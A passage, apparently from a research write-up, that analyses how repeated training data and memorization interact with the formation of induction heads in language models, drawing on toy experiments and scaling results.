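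Speed matters most before the general skill exists, so it is a poor explanation for much of the 2022 damage. With 122 copies spread over 100 billion tokens, a model goes through the pool of repeated data once every 0.8 billion tokens. By the time induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models, it would have made only three to six passes, so it probably learned to copy before it had memorized much. With 1,220 copies, it would have made 30 to 60 passes by then, so memorization could have interfered much earlier.

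Model size affects this race because larger networks memorize faster, while Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on when induction heads form. Their formula gives the number of training updates before the heads appear as

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of inputs per update and C is the number of tokens in each input. It held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Larger models should therefore be vulnerable to fewer copies, as the training sweeps found. The race does not explain why still larger models would recover at the same repeat count, except in the untested upper part of Song and Ye's curves.

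The evidence for shared capacity is more mixed. Capacity limits how much a network can memorize, and it probably sets the upper threshold for the Markov chains. But in Singh and colleagues' network, the strategies competed over what the heads in the earlier layer attended to, rather than over storage space. Such competition could explain how a pool of repeated data that fills only a few percent of a language model's capacity does so much damage.

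A language model has far more components than these networks, so learning one strategy may not displace another. Singh and colleagues' main model had 16 attention heads in total. A model with hundreds could recall one passage from memory and copy from another, and it could keep several induction heads even if others switched to memorizing.

The toy experiments also measure displacement differently from test loss. Swapped labels and unfamiliar chains make memorized answers useless or wrong, so a network that relies on memory fails completely. Ordinary held-out text rarely contradicts what a model has memorized, so a model could rely much more on memory with little change in test loss. Test loss could also rise because many skills weaken partially, which a task with only two strategies cannot represent.
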